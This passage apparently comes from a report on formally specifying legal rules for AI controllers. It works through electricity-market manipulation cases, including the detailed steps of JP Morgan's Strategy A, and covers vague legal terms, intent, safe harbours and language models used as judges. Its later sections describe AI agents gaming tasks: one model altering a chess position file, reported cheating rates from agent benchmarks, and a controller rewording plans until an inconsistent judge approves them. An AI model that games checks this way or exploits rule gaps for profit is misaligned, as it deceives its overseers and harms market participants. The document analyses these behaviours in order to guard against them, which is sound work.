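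Software applies both tests automatically only in "constrained areas", where grid bottlenecks limit competition. New York City is the main example. The conduct threshold in these areas can be much lower when a bottleneck is active, and it depends on past prices and how often bottlenecks occur. Elsewhere, NYISO normally asks the owner for an explanation first and takes no action if it is satisfied that the offer was competitive, so even this very numerical rule depends partly on an official's judgment.

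The tariff has separate tests for guarantee payments, which top up a plant's income when market revenue doesn't cover its offer. A flagged offer has a material effect if it raises a plant's guarantee payments for the day by 200 percent, or by 50 percent in a constrained area, even if the market price doesn't change.

NYISO has a stricter test for plants outside constrained areas that it runs for reliability even though their offers weren't competitive. The test applies if, for example, no other owner could have met the need. NYISO then skips the separate impact test and replaces any energy offer that exceeds the reference level by more than 10 percent or $10/MWh, whichever is *greater*. At a reference level of $45, the limit falls from $145 to $55.

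A controller can check the conduct test before it submits an offer, but it can't run the impact test because it doesn't know its competitors' offers. A cautious specification would therefore treat the conduct threshold as a hard limit:

G( Offer ≤ R + min(3R, 100) )

A learning controller could get around this limit by raising its accepted offers a little each week, which would push up its reference level. NYISO may exclude offers that move the reference level far from the plant's costs, but it might not notice them, so the specification should calculate R from fuel prices and the plant's efficiency.

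Staying below the threshold doesn't make an offer lawful. NYISO must ask FERC for permission to act if an offer passes the conduct test but still departs significantly from competitive behaviour and doubles prices or guarantee payments, unless NYISO finds a legitimate competitive reason. The formula omits "departs significantly", which is an open-ended standard.

### How Strategy A worked

California has its own version of guarantee payments, usually called make-whole payments. The market price may not cover the cost of starting a plant and running it at minimum output. If the grid operator's software schedules a plant that offered $50/MWh and the market price is $30/MWh, the grid operator pays the missing $20/MWh. The payment depends on the plant's offer, which may be more than the plant spent.

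The Huntington Beach units lost money for the first eight months of 2010. They were old and inefficient, and the day-ahead price averaged only $30 to $35, so the software rarely scheduled them. In September, JP Morgan began what FERC's staff later labelled Strategy A:

1. **Ask the maximum for minimum output.** The offer for one unit was $8,199 an hour for the first 91 MW. This was about $90/MWh, or twice the estimated cost, and the highest offer that California's rules allowed.
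2. **Offer everything above the minimum at −$30/MWh.** This was the lowest offer allowed. At full output, the plant's average price was (8,199 − 134 × 30)/225, or about $19/MWh. The software saw a cheap plant and scheduled it.
3. **Buy back the energy above the minimum.** In the real-time market, JP Morgan typically bid about 120% of the day-ahead price to be released from producing this energy. The operator often accepted and told the plant to run at its minimum.

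The third step made the strategy profitable. If the plant had run at full output with a market price of $32, it would have earned $7,200 an hour in market revenue. Its offers added up to only $4,179, so on a simple calculation the operator would have owed it no make-whole payment. But the payment formula included a factor for how much of the scheduled extra energy the plant had produced. At minimum output this factor was zero, which largely removed the −$30 offers from the calculation. JP Morgan could then collect its full $90/MWh for the minimum output and keep the market revenue for the same energy.

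One unit's accounts for 22 September 2010 show the effect.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead revenue | $143,930 |
| Cost of buying energy back | −$71,968 |
| **Revenue at market prices** | **$71,962** |
| Fuel and other running costs | −$106,567 |
| **Loss at market prices** | **−$34,605** |
| Make-whole payments | $159,987 |
| **Profit** | **$125,382** |

Over six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments. An optimistic internal estimate put the profit from using similar offers at all the firm's California plants at $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018.

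In the 2013 settlement, JP Morgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. FERC's staff had concluded that the offers "falsely appeared economic" to the market software and that JP Morgan had intended to trigger the payments. The staff also found that the firm could usually predict the software's response because it had tested its strategies and studied the results. A reinforcement-learning agent finds profitable behaviour in much the same way, and it can run many more tests in a simulator.

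### Testing Strategy A on the two layers

New York's tests didn't apply in California, but they show how a well-designed numerical rule handles this kind of offer.

| Check | Limit | Strategy A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical output | 91 to 225 MW | About 91 MW in most hours | Passes |
| California's limit on the minimum-load offer | About $8,200 an hour | $8,199 | Passes |
| California's limits on energy offers | −$30 to $750 | −$30 | Passes |
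| New York's conduct test | $145 | About $90 | Passes |
| New York's test for running at too low a price | Market price below $9, if it worsens congestion | $30 to $35 | Passes |
| New York's reliability test | $55 | About $90 | Doesn't apply |

The reliability test would have caught the offer if it had applied, but it covers only plants that the operator runs for reliability. The market software had chosen this plant on price because of JP Morgan's low offers. The lower threshold for a constrained area might also have caught the offer.

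The offer would also have failed the impact test for guarantee payments if NYISO had applied it. At a market price of $32, an honest offer of $45 earns a top-up of $13/MWh and an offer of $90 earns $58, an increase of about 346 percent, well above the limit of 200 percent. However, NYISO runs the impact test only on offers that have failed the conduct test. This order spares honest plants from needless intervention, but it also means that an offer at twice a plant's cost is never tested for impact.

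A verifier would therefore certify a controller that used Strategy A. Lowering the threshold to $80 would catch this offer, but JP Morgan could then have asked for $79. The problem comes from the combination of offers, but each formula checks only one offer at a time.

### A rule about where the profit comes from

A third layer could forbid the pattern in the accounts: no schedule that loses money at market prices and profits from side payments. Let M be the revenue at market prices, C the running cost and S the side payments, all for one day:

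G( DayEnds ⇒ ¬( M < C ∧ M + S > C ) )

On 22 September, M was $71,962 and C was $106,567, so the plant lost money at market prices. With side payments, its revenue was $231,949, so it made a profit overall. The formula reports a breach without using any information about JP Morgan's intent.

In the spring of 2011, JP Morgan used a very different strategy. Its plants offered energy at −$30 late in the evening and at $999 for the first two hours after midnight. Because the plants couldn't reduce their output instantly, the operator had to keep buying while they slowed down, and it paid $999 when the market price was about $12. Between April and mid-June, the firm earned about $17 million at market prices, spent $29 million on running costs and received $32 million in side payments. The formula also reports a breach when applied to this whole period.

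But the rule misses strategies that fail to make a profit. On one day in February 2011, JP Morgan alternated its hourly offers to MISO between about $10 and as much as $178. The plant couldn't switch off and on every hour, so the software scheduled it in the expensive hours. MISO blocked the side payments, and the firm lost $139,000. FERC's staff still counted this as manipulation, but under the formula it isn't a breach because the firm made no profit. For a controller, M, C and S should therefore be forecasts made before it submits an offer. The world model then has to include the market software and the payment formulas.

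The rule also misses plants that make even a small profit at market prices. At a price of $46/MWh, a plant with costs of $45/MWh could ask $90/MWh for its minimum output, collect another $44/MWh in side payments, and still pass. The formula adds up the whole day, so a controller could also use profitable afternoons to hide manipulation at night. Checking every hour separately would prevent this but make things harder for honest plants.

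### An honest plant that needs the same payments

Suppose a town needs a nearby plant to keep its voltage stable while a power line is under repair. The grid operator orders a plant like the one at Huntington Beach to run at 91 MW for 24 hours. The market price is $32 and the plant's cost is $45. The owner offered the minimum output at $50, in case gas became more expensive before delivery.

| | Honest plant | Strategy A, 22 September 2010 |
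|---|---|---|
| Revenue at market prices | $69,888 | $71,962 |
| Running cost | $98,280 | $106,567 |
| Side payments | $39,312 | $159,987 |
| Profit | $10,920 | $125,382 |
| Result under the new rule | Breach | Breach |

Make-whole payments exist for plants like this one. If the owner had offered exactly $45, the profit would have been zero and the offer would have passed the rule. But an owner can't predict costs to the dollar, and California allowed offers of up to twice the estimated cost. A controller that had to obey the rule might keep the plant from running, and the town's voltage would drop. The third layer should therefore restrict only the plant's offers. Once the operator has scheduled the plant, the controller should follow instructions as long as they are physically safe.

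A better rule compares the side payments with those the plant would have received if it had offered its electricity at cost:

SidePayments(actual offers) ≤ SidePayments(offers at cost) + margin

New York's allowance for reliability plants, $10/MWh, is a reasonable margin. For 91 MW over 24 hours, it comes to $21,840. The honest plant would have received $28,392 with offers at cost, because the operator needed it anyway. Adding the allowance gives a limit of $50,232, and the plant passes. Under Strategy A, offers at cost would probably have earned nothing, because the software rarely scheduled a $45 plant when the price was about $32. The limit is then $21,840, and the actual payments were more than seven times that amount.

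This comparison depends on how the team defines cost. A plant may have a good reason to sell below its fuel cost overnight. At a price of $32, running for eight hours at minimum output loses $9,464, which is worthwhile if shutting down and restarting would cost $20,000. The "offers at cost" must include this saving, or the rule will flag a sensible low offer as an attempt to win a schedule by deception.

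The plant's owner also needs to predict how the market would have turned out with different offers. The market operator can rerun its own software, but the owner doesn't know what competitors offered. The controller could test its offers against a range of plausible markets and switch to cost-based offers if the originals would breach a rule in any of them. This fallback is practical, since JP Morgan used cost-based offers from July 2011 to February 2012 while it considered other strategies.

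Developers can also reduce the incentive during training by counting side payments only up to the plant's actual loss. For 22 September, the reward would include $34,605 of the $159,987, and the day's profit would be zero, so Strategy A would earn no more than leaving the plant switched off. This change makes the controller much less likely to learn ways around the rule, but it doesn't prove that the controller obeys it.

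### Rule changes that came after the fact

On 25 March 2011, California's operator asked FERC to approve a rule change that would block Strategy A. A week later, JP Morgan began making the $999 after-midnight offers. In 2011 and 2012, the operators in California and the Midwest made four emergency requests for rule changes that would apply from the day of filing, so that the abuse couldn't continue while FERC decided. California also made a fifth request, which asked for fast approval. JP Morgan's offers prompted all five requests, and FERC approved each one.

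FERC's staff counted 12 strategies, and JP Morgan began ten of them while the staff were investigating. The table applies New York's $145 threshold to some of these ten, assuming every plant had a reference level of $45.

| Start | Method | Price the operator paid per MWh | Above $145? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Accept any price every third hour and ask a high price in between, when the plant can't shut down | $73 to $98 | No |
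| January 2011 | Offer a balancing service at any price, then charge for the energy needed to provide it | $60 to $88 | No |
| April 2011 | Offer −$30 before midnight and $999 after it | $999 | Yes |
| April 2011 | Sell reserve services for $1, then ask $999 to raise output enough to provide them | $999 | Yes |
| 2012 | Win three hours before midnight with a plant that must run for 24, then charge twice its cost for the other 21 | About $90 | No |

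A threshold would have stopped the most extreme offers, so it is worth including one in the second layer. It would have missed the subtler strategies, and banning each of those by name would have required a separate formula for every row. The comparison with offers at cost covers all five, because each time the firm used a cheap offer to make the operator buy something expensive.

Congress gave FERC broad power to police manipulation in 2005, after the energy company Enron exploited California's market. FERC decided not to define manipulation with a list because, it said in 2006, "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive".

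A verified specification has to be a finite list of formulas, so it can never cover everything that this power covers.

### Permitted trades with a deceptive purpose

JP Morgan settled, so no court ruled on its offers. In 2018, a federal court in Ohio considered a similar theory in FERC's case against Coaltrain Energy, a trading firm. The law firm Akin Gump analysed the ruling in *Federal Court Upholds FERC's Expansive Use of Anti-Market Manipulation Rule* (2018).

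Coaltrain traded contracts that pay out when electricity prices at two places on the grid diverge. In the summer of 2010, traders who paid to reserve transmission for these contracts received a share of a rebate. FERC alleged that Coaltrain chose places where prices would hardly differ so that it could collect the rebates, not to profit from the price difference. FERC didn't accuse the firm of breaking a specific market rule by making these trades.

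The court held that a deceptive purpose can make otherwise lawful trades fraudulent, and that using a product for something other than its intended purpose can be deceptive. It was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed that FERC's allegations were true and did not decide whether Coaltrain had manipulated the market.

Suppose a trade earns nothing from the price difference, costs $50 in transmission fees and brings a $70 rebate. The side-payment rule would flag it, even if the trader honestly but wrongly believed that prices would diverge. As with spoofing, the record would be the same whether the trader was after the rebate or expected prices to diverge. A rule based on forecasts works better, because a controller's log can record whether the trade was forecast to earn money from the price difference or only from the rebate.

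Akin Gump concludes that market participants now need to understand the purpose of market rules as well as their wording. A specification's record for each coded rule should therefore state the purpose of the rule, product or payment. For example, the entry for make-whole payments could say that they exist so that plants the operator needs do not run at a loss. A reviewer who reads this entry next to Strategy A's accounts should see the problem at once, even though every formula holds.

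### The American Efficient order

In April 2026, FERC applied a market rule whose wording refers to purpose. American Efficient, a North Carolina company, sold energy savings in capacity markets, where grid operators pay in advance for a commitment to supply power or reduce demand. It bought sales data from retailers and claimed the savings from efficient products their customers had bought. It paid one retailer 15 cents for the data on a refrigerator that cost $10,619.

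FERC found three independent violations and ordered the company and its affiliates to return about $410 million and pay a penalty of $722 million. Each of the three would need a different kind of predicate:

- **Ownership.** A seller must own the energy savings or have a contractual right to control them. American Efficient had contracts with retailers but none with the people who used the products. A program can check this once a lawyer has decided which contracts count.
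- **Design.** The market rules cover only projects "designed to achieve" a reduction in electricity use. FERC reads this as requiring savings that wouldn't have happened otherwise. It relied heavily on what the company's own staff had said about the purpose of the programme.
- **Manipulation.** FERC found that the company had misled the grid operators. For example, it didn't tell PJM, its largest market, that two other operators had disqualified it.

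Part of the design requirement can still become a formula. American Efficient also claimed savings from products that retailers had sold before they signed a contract with it, and its payments can't have caused those sales. A simple comparison of dates would have rejected them:

G( SavingClaimed ⇒ SaleDate ≥ ContractDate )

These earlier sales made up about a third of the capacity it sold in some markets and years. But the formula is only a necessary condition. The refrigerator would have satisfied the formula if the customer had bought it a day after the retailer signed, even though 15 cents would hardly have changed how the retailer sold it.

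American Efficient denies wrongdoing, and the courts may still overturn the order. The National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged 'Brazen' Capacity Market Fraud* (2026) explains that the company chose a procedure that doesn't let it ask FERC for a rehearing. If the company doesn't pay, FERC has to sue in a federal district court, which examines the facts and the law afresh. The losing side can then appeal. The company had separately argued that FERC's process violates its right to a jury trial. Steptoe's *District Court Rules That FERC Enforcement Proceedings Do Not Violate the Constitutional Right to Trial by Jury* reports that a district court refused to halt the process while that case continues.

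The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 18 July 2026, with assets of at most $10 million and liabilities of about $1.4 billion (Carolina Journal, *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order*). Later that month, Inside Climate News' *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that neither side had yet taken the penalty to a district court. FERC still listed the case as pending on 1 December. Its reading of "designed to achieve" is therefore provisional.

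## Handling vague terms, intent and official discretion

The electricity cases mix four obstacles to formalization. Vague terms leave it unclear which acts a rule covers. Rules about intent make the same act lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Officials have discretion to waive a rule or excuse a breach. Lawmakers change the rules when someone finds a way around them. Separating these obstacles helps because a remedy for one may not address another.

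### Vague terms

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained vagueness with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this uncertainty "open texture" and said it arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars, and until somebody does, there is no correct definition of "vehicle" for a programmer to encode.

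Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected in 1958 that even clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The formula "if x is a vehicle, then x is not in the park" flags the truck, though the council probably didn't mean to ban memorials. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) goes further, arguing that rules in natural language can never fully specify what someone should do.

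Formalizing such a rule can still be useful, because a coder can leave the predicate undecided for toy cars and still check ordinary cars reliably. How useful it is depends on how many of a system's decisions involve unclear cases.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that will make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* lists the ten principles in a draft from June 2026. The first requires cars to obey traffic law, which engineers can partly write as formulas. Others use vaguer terms, requiring a car to respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and be considerate around pedestrians. If a ball rolls out between parked cars and a self-driving car passes it at 29 mph where the limit is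 30, the car obeys the speed limit, but a careful driver would have slowed down. How much the driver would have slowed depends on the visibility and on whether a child is likely to follow the ball.

The UK government's proposed safety principles for automated vehicles describe behaviours instead of setting numerical targets. The trade association techUK welcomed this approach in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but asked for more guidance on applying the principles. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the transport secretary must consider the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and when assessing the whole fleet each year. Parliament still has to approve the final version.

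Recordings of ordinary traffic can't simply supply the missing numbers. Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the standard is higher than that of an average driver, who may be tired or distracted.

### Intent

If a grid battery stays idle for an hour on an evening when electricity is scarce, its power log does not show why. The controller may be saving the charge for a more valuable hour, which is normally lawful, or keeping supply short so that the owner's other plants earn more, which could be manipulation.

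It is also unclear whether the purpose that counts is that of the developer who chose the training objective, the operator who put the controller into service, or the controller itself. The Coaltrain ruling on electricity trading is a partial analogy. According to Akin Gump, the court accepted that people who took part in decisions to carry out a scheme could be liable even if they placed no trades, but held that researching or designing a scheme is not in itself a violation. By the same reasoning, an operator who knows what a controller has learned and runs it anyway takes a greater legal risk than an engineer who only wrote the training code.

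The court also accepted that severe recklessness can count as intent. It described such recklessness as highly unreasonable conduct that is an extreme departure from ordinary care. An operator who never examines how its controller makes money might meet that description without wanting to manipulate anything.

Participants at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge discussed whether software can have intentions of its own. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) contrast realists, who look for an actual mental state, with interpretivists, who attribute whatever intention best explains and predicts a system's behaviour. Participants split evenly between the two approaches for humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems.

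The interpretivist approach suggests a test that engineers can run by removing the suspicious effect from the world model and checking whether the controller still chooses the same action. Suppose the idle battery holds 10 MWh, and keeping it out of the market raises the price by €15/MWh for the owner's other plants, which are selling 40 MWh.

| Choice | Gain if the price reacts | Gain if the price doesn't react |
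|---|---|---|
| Sell now at €100/MWh | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Wait and sell later at €90/MWh | €900 + €600 = €1,500 | €900 |

The controller waits only if waiting raises the price, which is good evidence that its purpose is to raise the price. If the later price were €120/MWh even without this effect, the controller would earn €1,200 by waiting, so it would have a sufficient lawful reason to wait.

The test has limits. It works for a controller that plans with an explicit world model, but a trained neural network may have no such model to change, so engineers would have to retrain the network in the altered market. A seller can also have an innocent reason to consider its effect on prices, as when it spreads out a large sale to avoid depressing the price. A controller can pass the test even if its operator is reckless.

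Lawmakers can write rules that don't require intent. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of the European Commission's guidelines on manipulative AI techniques, which cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A verifier doesn't have to establish intent to apply such a rule, but still needs a definition of manipulation.

### Official discretion

A specification can represent an official's permission as a predicate that stays false until the official grants it, and can leave out a police officer's leniency towards speeding. Discretion is much harder to formalize when the rule itself requires someone to weigh competing interests. The law of war, for example, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The workshop's proceedings quote a German statement that "no abstract calculations" of this advantage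 are possible. A programmer could assign numbers to the harm and the advantage, but would then be making the judgment that the law leaves to a commander and, later, perhaps a court.

Lawmakers expect officials to enforce some rules leniently. If millions of AI systems obey such a rule to the letter, it will restrict far more conduct than lawmakers expected. The proceedings conclude that AI systems probably shouldn't follow every law perfectly, but don't settle which laws they may follow less strictly. For a single power plant or battery, strict obedience is safer because its operator can ask the regulator for an exemption.

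### Changes in the law

Lawmakers often discover a loophole only when someone uses it. They can prepare for this by combining a precise rule with a vague one, as Britain did for car marketing in July 2026. According to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026), companies may use eight terms, including "self-driving" and "driverless", only for vehicles that the government has authorised or listed. A separate offence covers any other marketing that is likely to confuse people into thinking an unauthorised car can drive itself.

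A program can check for the listed terms fairly easily, though it has to allow "automated windscreen wipers", because "automated" is protected only when it describes the whole vehicle or its overall driving ability. The program would also allow "robotaxi", which isn't on the list. The department expects to deal with that word under the confusion offence, which can make a new slogan illegal before anyone has added it to a list.

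A company can't always defend itself by arguing that nobody had listed its conduct as a violation. In the Coaltrain case, the traders argued that they had no fair notice that their strategy could be unlawful. The court disagreed because FERC's rule already covered conduct meant to interfere with a well-functioning market. A specification that was complete when deployed can therefore become incomplete even if the text of the law doesn't change.

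### When rules cost less than standards

Lawmakers sometimes choose vague standards over precise rules to save money. The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained why in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), quoted in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023). Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance, but standards usually cost more to use, because people need advice before they act and a court has to work out the content afterwards. A rule therefore costs less overall when many similar cases will arise, and a standard costs less when cases are rare or varied.

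Let W be the cost of writing the law and A the cost of applying it once. Ignoring the cost of mistakes, a rule becomes cheaper when the number of decisions n satisfies

n > (W_rule − W_standard) / (A_standard − A_rule)

The amounts in this table are illustrative. Writing the standard costs £100,000 and applying the rule costs £1 per decision throughout.

| Situation | Writing the rule | Applying the standard once | Decisions before the rule is cheaper |
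|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | £1,000,000 | £100 | About 9,100 |
| AI applies the standard | £1,000,000 | £2 | 900,000 |
| AI also helps write the rule | £200,000 | £2 | 100,000 |

AI lowers the cost of both judging individual cases, which favours standards, and drafting, which favours rules, so its overall effect is uncertain. A battery controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. In the last row, a single battery would make enough decisions within a year to justify a rule.

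*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* argues that AI reverses Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards. In its view, rules are too brittle for complex situations, but an AI system can learn standards from data, so it doesn't need a court to settle their meaning before it acts. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in 2017 that the distinction would disappear, because machines would turn broad standards into precise instructions for each situation.

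Both arguments understate the consequences of a wrong prediction. A model can predict at little expense how a court would apply "careful and competent", but the prediction doesn't bind the court. If 1% of a battery's 105,000 yearly decisions turn out to be unlawful, the operator has more than 1,000 breaches to answer for, so the savings in the table matter only if the model's judgments are reliable.

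### Why an optimizer makes the gaps worse

People who drive or trade in ordinary ways rarely stumble on a small gap in a rule. An optimizer searches for the most profitable action that satisfies its specification, and a perfect optimizer will always choose that action, even if it lies in a tiny gap. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI system with the world's financial data, all its laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally" would find many new loopholes, some beyond human comprehension.

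Lawyers already look for loopholes, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) compares to security flaws in software. A company can search for loopholes far more cheaply with software than with lawyers, and an automated controller can exploit one thousands of times before a regulator notices.

AI agents already exploit badly specified tasks. In early 2025, researchers asked language models to beat a much stronger chess program. According to TIME, one model wrote that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly, and then altered the file that recorded the positions of the pieces.

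Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often agents pass a check without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

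According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan warns that even a low cheating rate leads to frequent dishonest actions, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 chances a day would cheat between five and six times a week.

The rates also depend on the test. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, put Opus 5.5 at 11%, the lowest of the models it compared, and Grok at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Both tests give language-model agents tasks with an opportunity to cheat, so their figures don't predict how often a battery controller would break market rules. The low rates do show that developers can train models to cheat less, but a controller rewarded only for profit has had no such training.

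### Stricter limits

The simplest way to handle a vague term is to stay well clear of the disputed cases. At 108 km/h, lawyers might argue about whether a gap of 20 m or 30 m is sufficient under German law, but few would object to 54 m, the distance given by the rule of thumb that German drivers learn. An engineer can write "gap ≥ 54 m" as a formula, and a verifier can check it even if the legal minimum remains disputed.

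Extreme caution reduces performance and sometimes causes a new breach. In dense traffic, other drivers will keep moving into a 54 m gap, and a car that brakes each time to restore it may obstruct the traffic behind. Britain's draft principles require cars to behave predictably as well as safely, so an extremely cautious car could violate one principle while satisfying another.

A wide margin works best for terms that describe a quantity, such as a "sufficient" distance. It is less useful for rules about intent, since a small order can be as deceptive as a large one. A specification can still forbid a whole type of action that is hard to justify, such as placing any order that a battery couldn't fulfil.

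### Thresholds and safe harbours

A regulator can reduce uncertainty by publishing a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which it will treat conduct as lawful. For example, regulators might suspect a company that buys back its own shares of propping up the price. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-18, the way the company buys the shares doesn't count as manipulation if it meets conditions on timing, price, volume and the use of brokers. The volume condition normally limits daily purchases to 25% of the shares' average daily trading volume.

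A safe harbour suits a controller because the controller can treat the conditions as hard limits, and its operator doesn't need to guess how a court would apply the vague standard. Conduct outside the harbour isn't automatically unlawful, so the safe harbour doesn't prohibit unusual but honest behaviour by others.

The weakness of a safe harbour is that an optimizer will look for harmful conduct that meets its conditions. The buyback rule therefore excludes purchases that meet the conditions but form part of a scheme to evade securities law. This exclusion protects the market, but it makes intent relevant again. The regulator also has to keep the numerical limits up to date. A safe harbour helps an operator only if the regulator publishes one, which Britain has so far avoided doing for careful driving.

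### Learned predicates

Engineers can train a classifier on examples that people have labelled instead of defining a vague term. The program that learned to recognize spoofing in a simulated stock market was trained this way. Such a classifier can capture patterns that nobody knows how to write down, and it may run fast enough to use in a controller.

The labels used to train a classifier determine what it learns. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) quotes a scholar who describes the legal idea of reasonable conduct as "partly statistical and partly prescriptive". A classifier trained on ordinary driving learns what people usually do. To learn what a careful and competent driver would do, it needs examples that someone has selected as careful and competent driving, and different experts may select different ones.

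A more serious problem is that the controller may exploit the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a controller compares many possible schedules for the next day, of which 1,000 are unlawful, and the classifier correctly rejects 99% of these. The remaining ten pass. If they are more profitable than every lawful schedule, the controller will choose one of them despite the classifier's 99% accuracy. Developers can reduce this risk by repeatedly having people label the controller's own plans and adding them to the training data. This finds more of the mistakes but can't prove that none remain.

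### Language models as judges

A language model can read the law in its original wording, so nobody has to define its vague terms in advance. Some evidence suggests that models understand rules. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' judgments about rule violations reflect more than memorized answers.

In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment, a rigid one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. The team then determined which of the three was closest to each model's outcome.

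| Closest judgment, out of 128 cases | GPT-5.6 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The court's | 120 | 70 |
| Rigid | 7 | 19 |
| Unsupported grounds | 1 | 39 |

GPT-5.6 made few mistakes, and in most of them it was too rigid. The smaller open-weight model more often relied on grounds that the record didn't support. All the cases had received publicity, so a model might have recognized some of them even though the team hid names and outcomes.

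An earlier experiment also found rigidity. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, while sympathy had some influence on the human judges. Posner and Saran call this apparent weakness of human judges "actually a strength" because it lets them depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes the passage. For a controller, the model's formalism might prevent some self-serving excuses, but it might also allow a scheme that obeys the text and defeats its purpose.

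A judge should also give the same answer to the same question. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models five times with settings that minimize randomness and found at least 95.54% agreement. Models were less consistent when the wording changed. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on four general tasks, using two instructions that meant the same thing. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by enough to matter in practice. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found similar instability when models interpreted the ordinary meaning of legal language.

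Adding more rules also changes the verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge whether each of 500 conversations between users and AI systems broke any of 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification for its models. The models judged each conversation once against all the rules together and once with a separate question for each rule. The two methods should agree, because a conversation that breaks one rule breaks the set.

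Checking rules one at a time often gave different results from checking them together. In one conversation, an AI system told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when given only the rule on regulated advice, but not when given all 57 rules. The results differed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with the full set. In nearly all these cases, checking the rules together gave the more lenient result, including for some of the most important safety rules.

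Requiring a judge to go through the rules one by one reduced the inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. Training one of the models for consistency worked better, as did rewriting the rules to make their relationships explicit. Lawyers also read a provision alongside the ones around it, so the separate verdicts aren't necessarily correct. But for a limit that must never be overridden, asking about each rule separately and accepting more false alarms is safer.

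Models can also give different answers to contested legal questions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether five AI systems would recommend breaking a contract when a better opportunity arises and the other party would be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. Legal scholars disagree on this question, so an operator that chooses a model as its judge is also choosing which answer to apply.

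An optimizer can exploit an inconsistent judge. Suppose a controller describes its own plans to the judge, and each rewording of an unlawful plan has an independent 5% chance of approval. After 20 attempts, the controller has a 64% chance of getting the plan approved. The judge should therefore receive the facts from a separate log in a fixed format, and the controller should get only one attempt.

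### Referral to a person

Some decisions need a person with the authority to make them. Referring cases to that person is the most direct way to handle official discretion, because a model can predict whether a regulator will grant an exemption but can't grant it. Referral also helps with new schemes, because a person can notice that something is wrong before a rule prohibits it.

The system has to recognize which cases to refer. Disagreement between models is one possible signal. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used a panel of five models to find the most ambiguous of 56 rules for AI behaviour. It measured ambiguity by entropy, which for a share p of "yes" votes is

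H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, a vote of four to one about 0.72, and a vote of three to two about 0.97. An operator could refer every case with an entropy above a chosen value, though models can agree on a wrong answer.

Referral is practical only if it is rare. If a battery controller refers 1% of its five-minute decisions, a reviewer has to answer about three questions a day. At 20%, there would be about 58 a day, and the reviewer might start approving them without much thought. The controller also needs a lawful default while it waits for an answer, such as keeping its last approved schedule. A reviewer may have hours to consider a market offer due the next day, but there is no time for review when grid frequency suddenly drops.

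A reviewer can make mistakes, as when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus wasn't loading. So can judges. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner describes another experiment in which human judges reached inconsistent results about which jurisdiction's law applied and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

### Liability afterwards

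Lawmakers can also leave a standard vague and hold someone liable when a system violates it. Courts then decide with all the evidence available and can respond to schemes that nobody foresaw. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that companies can't escape liability by calling an AI agent unpredictable, because published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable.

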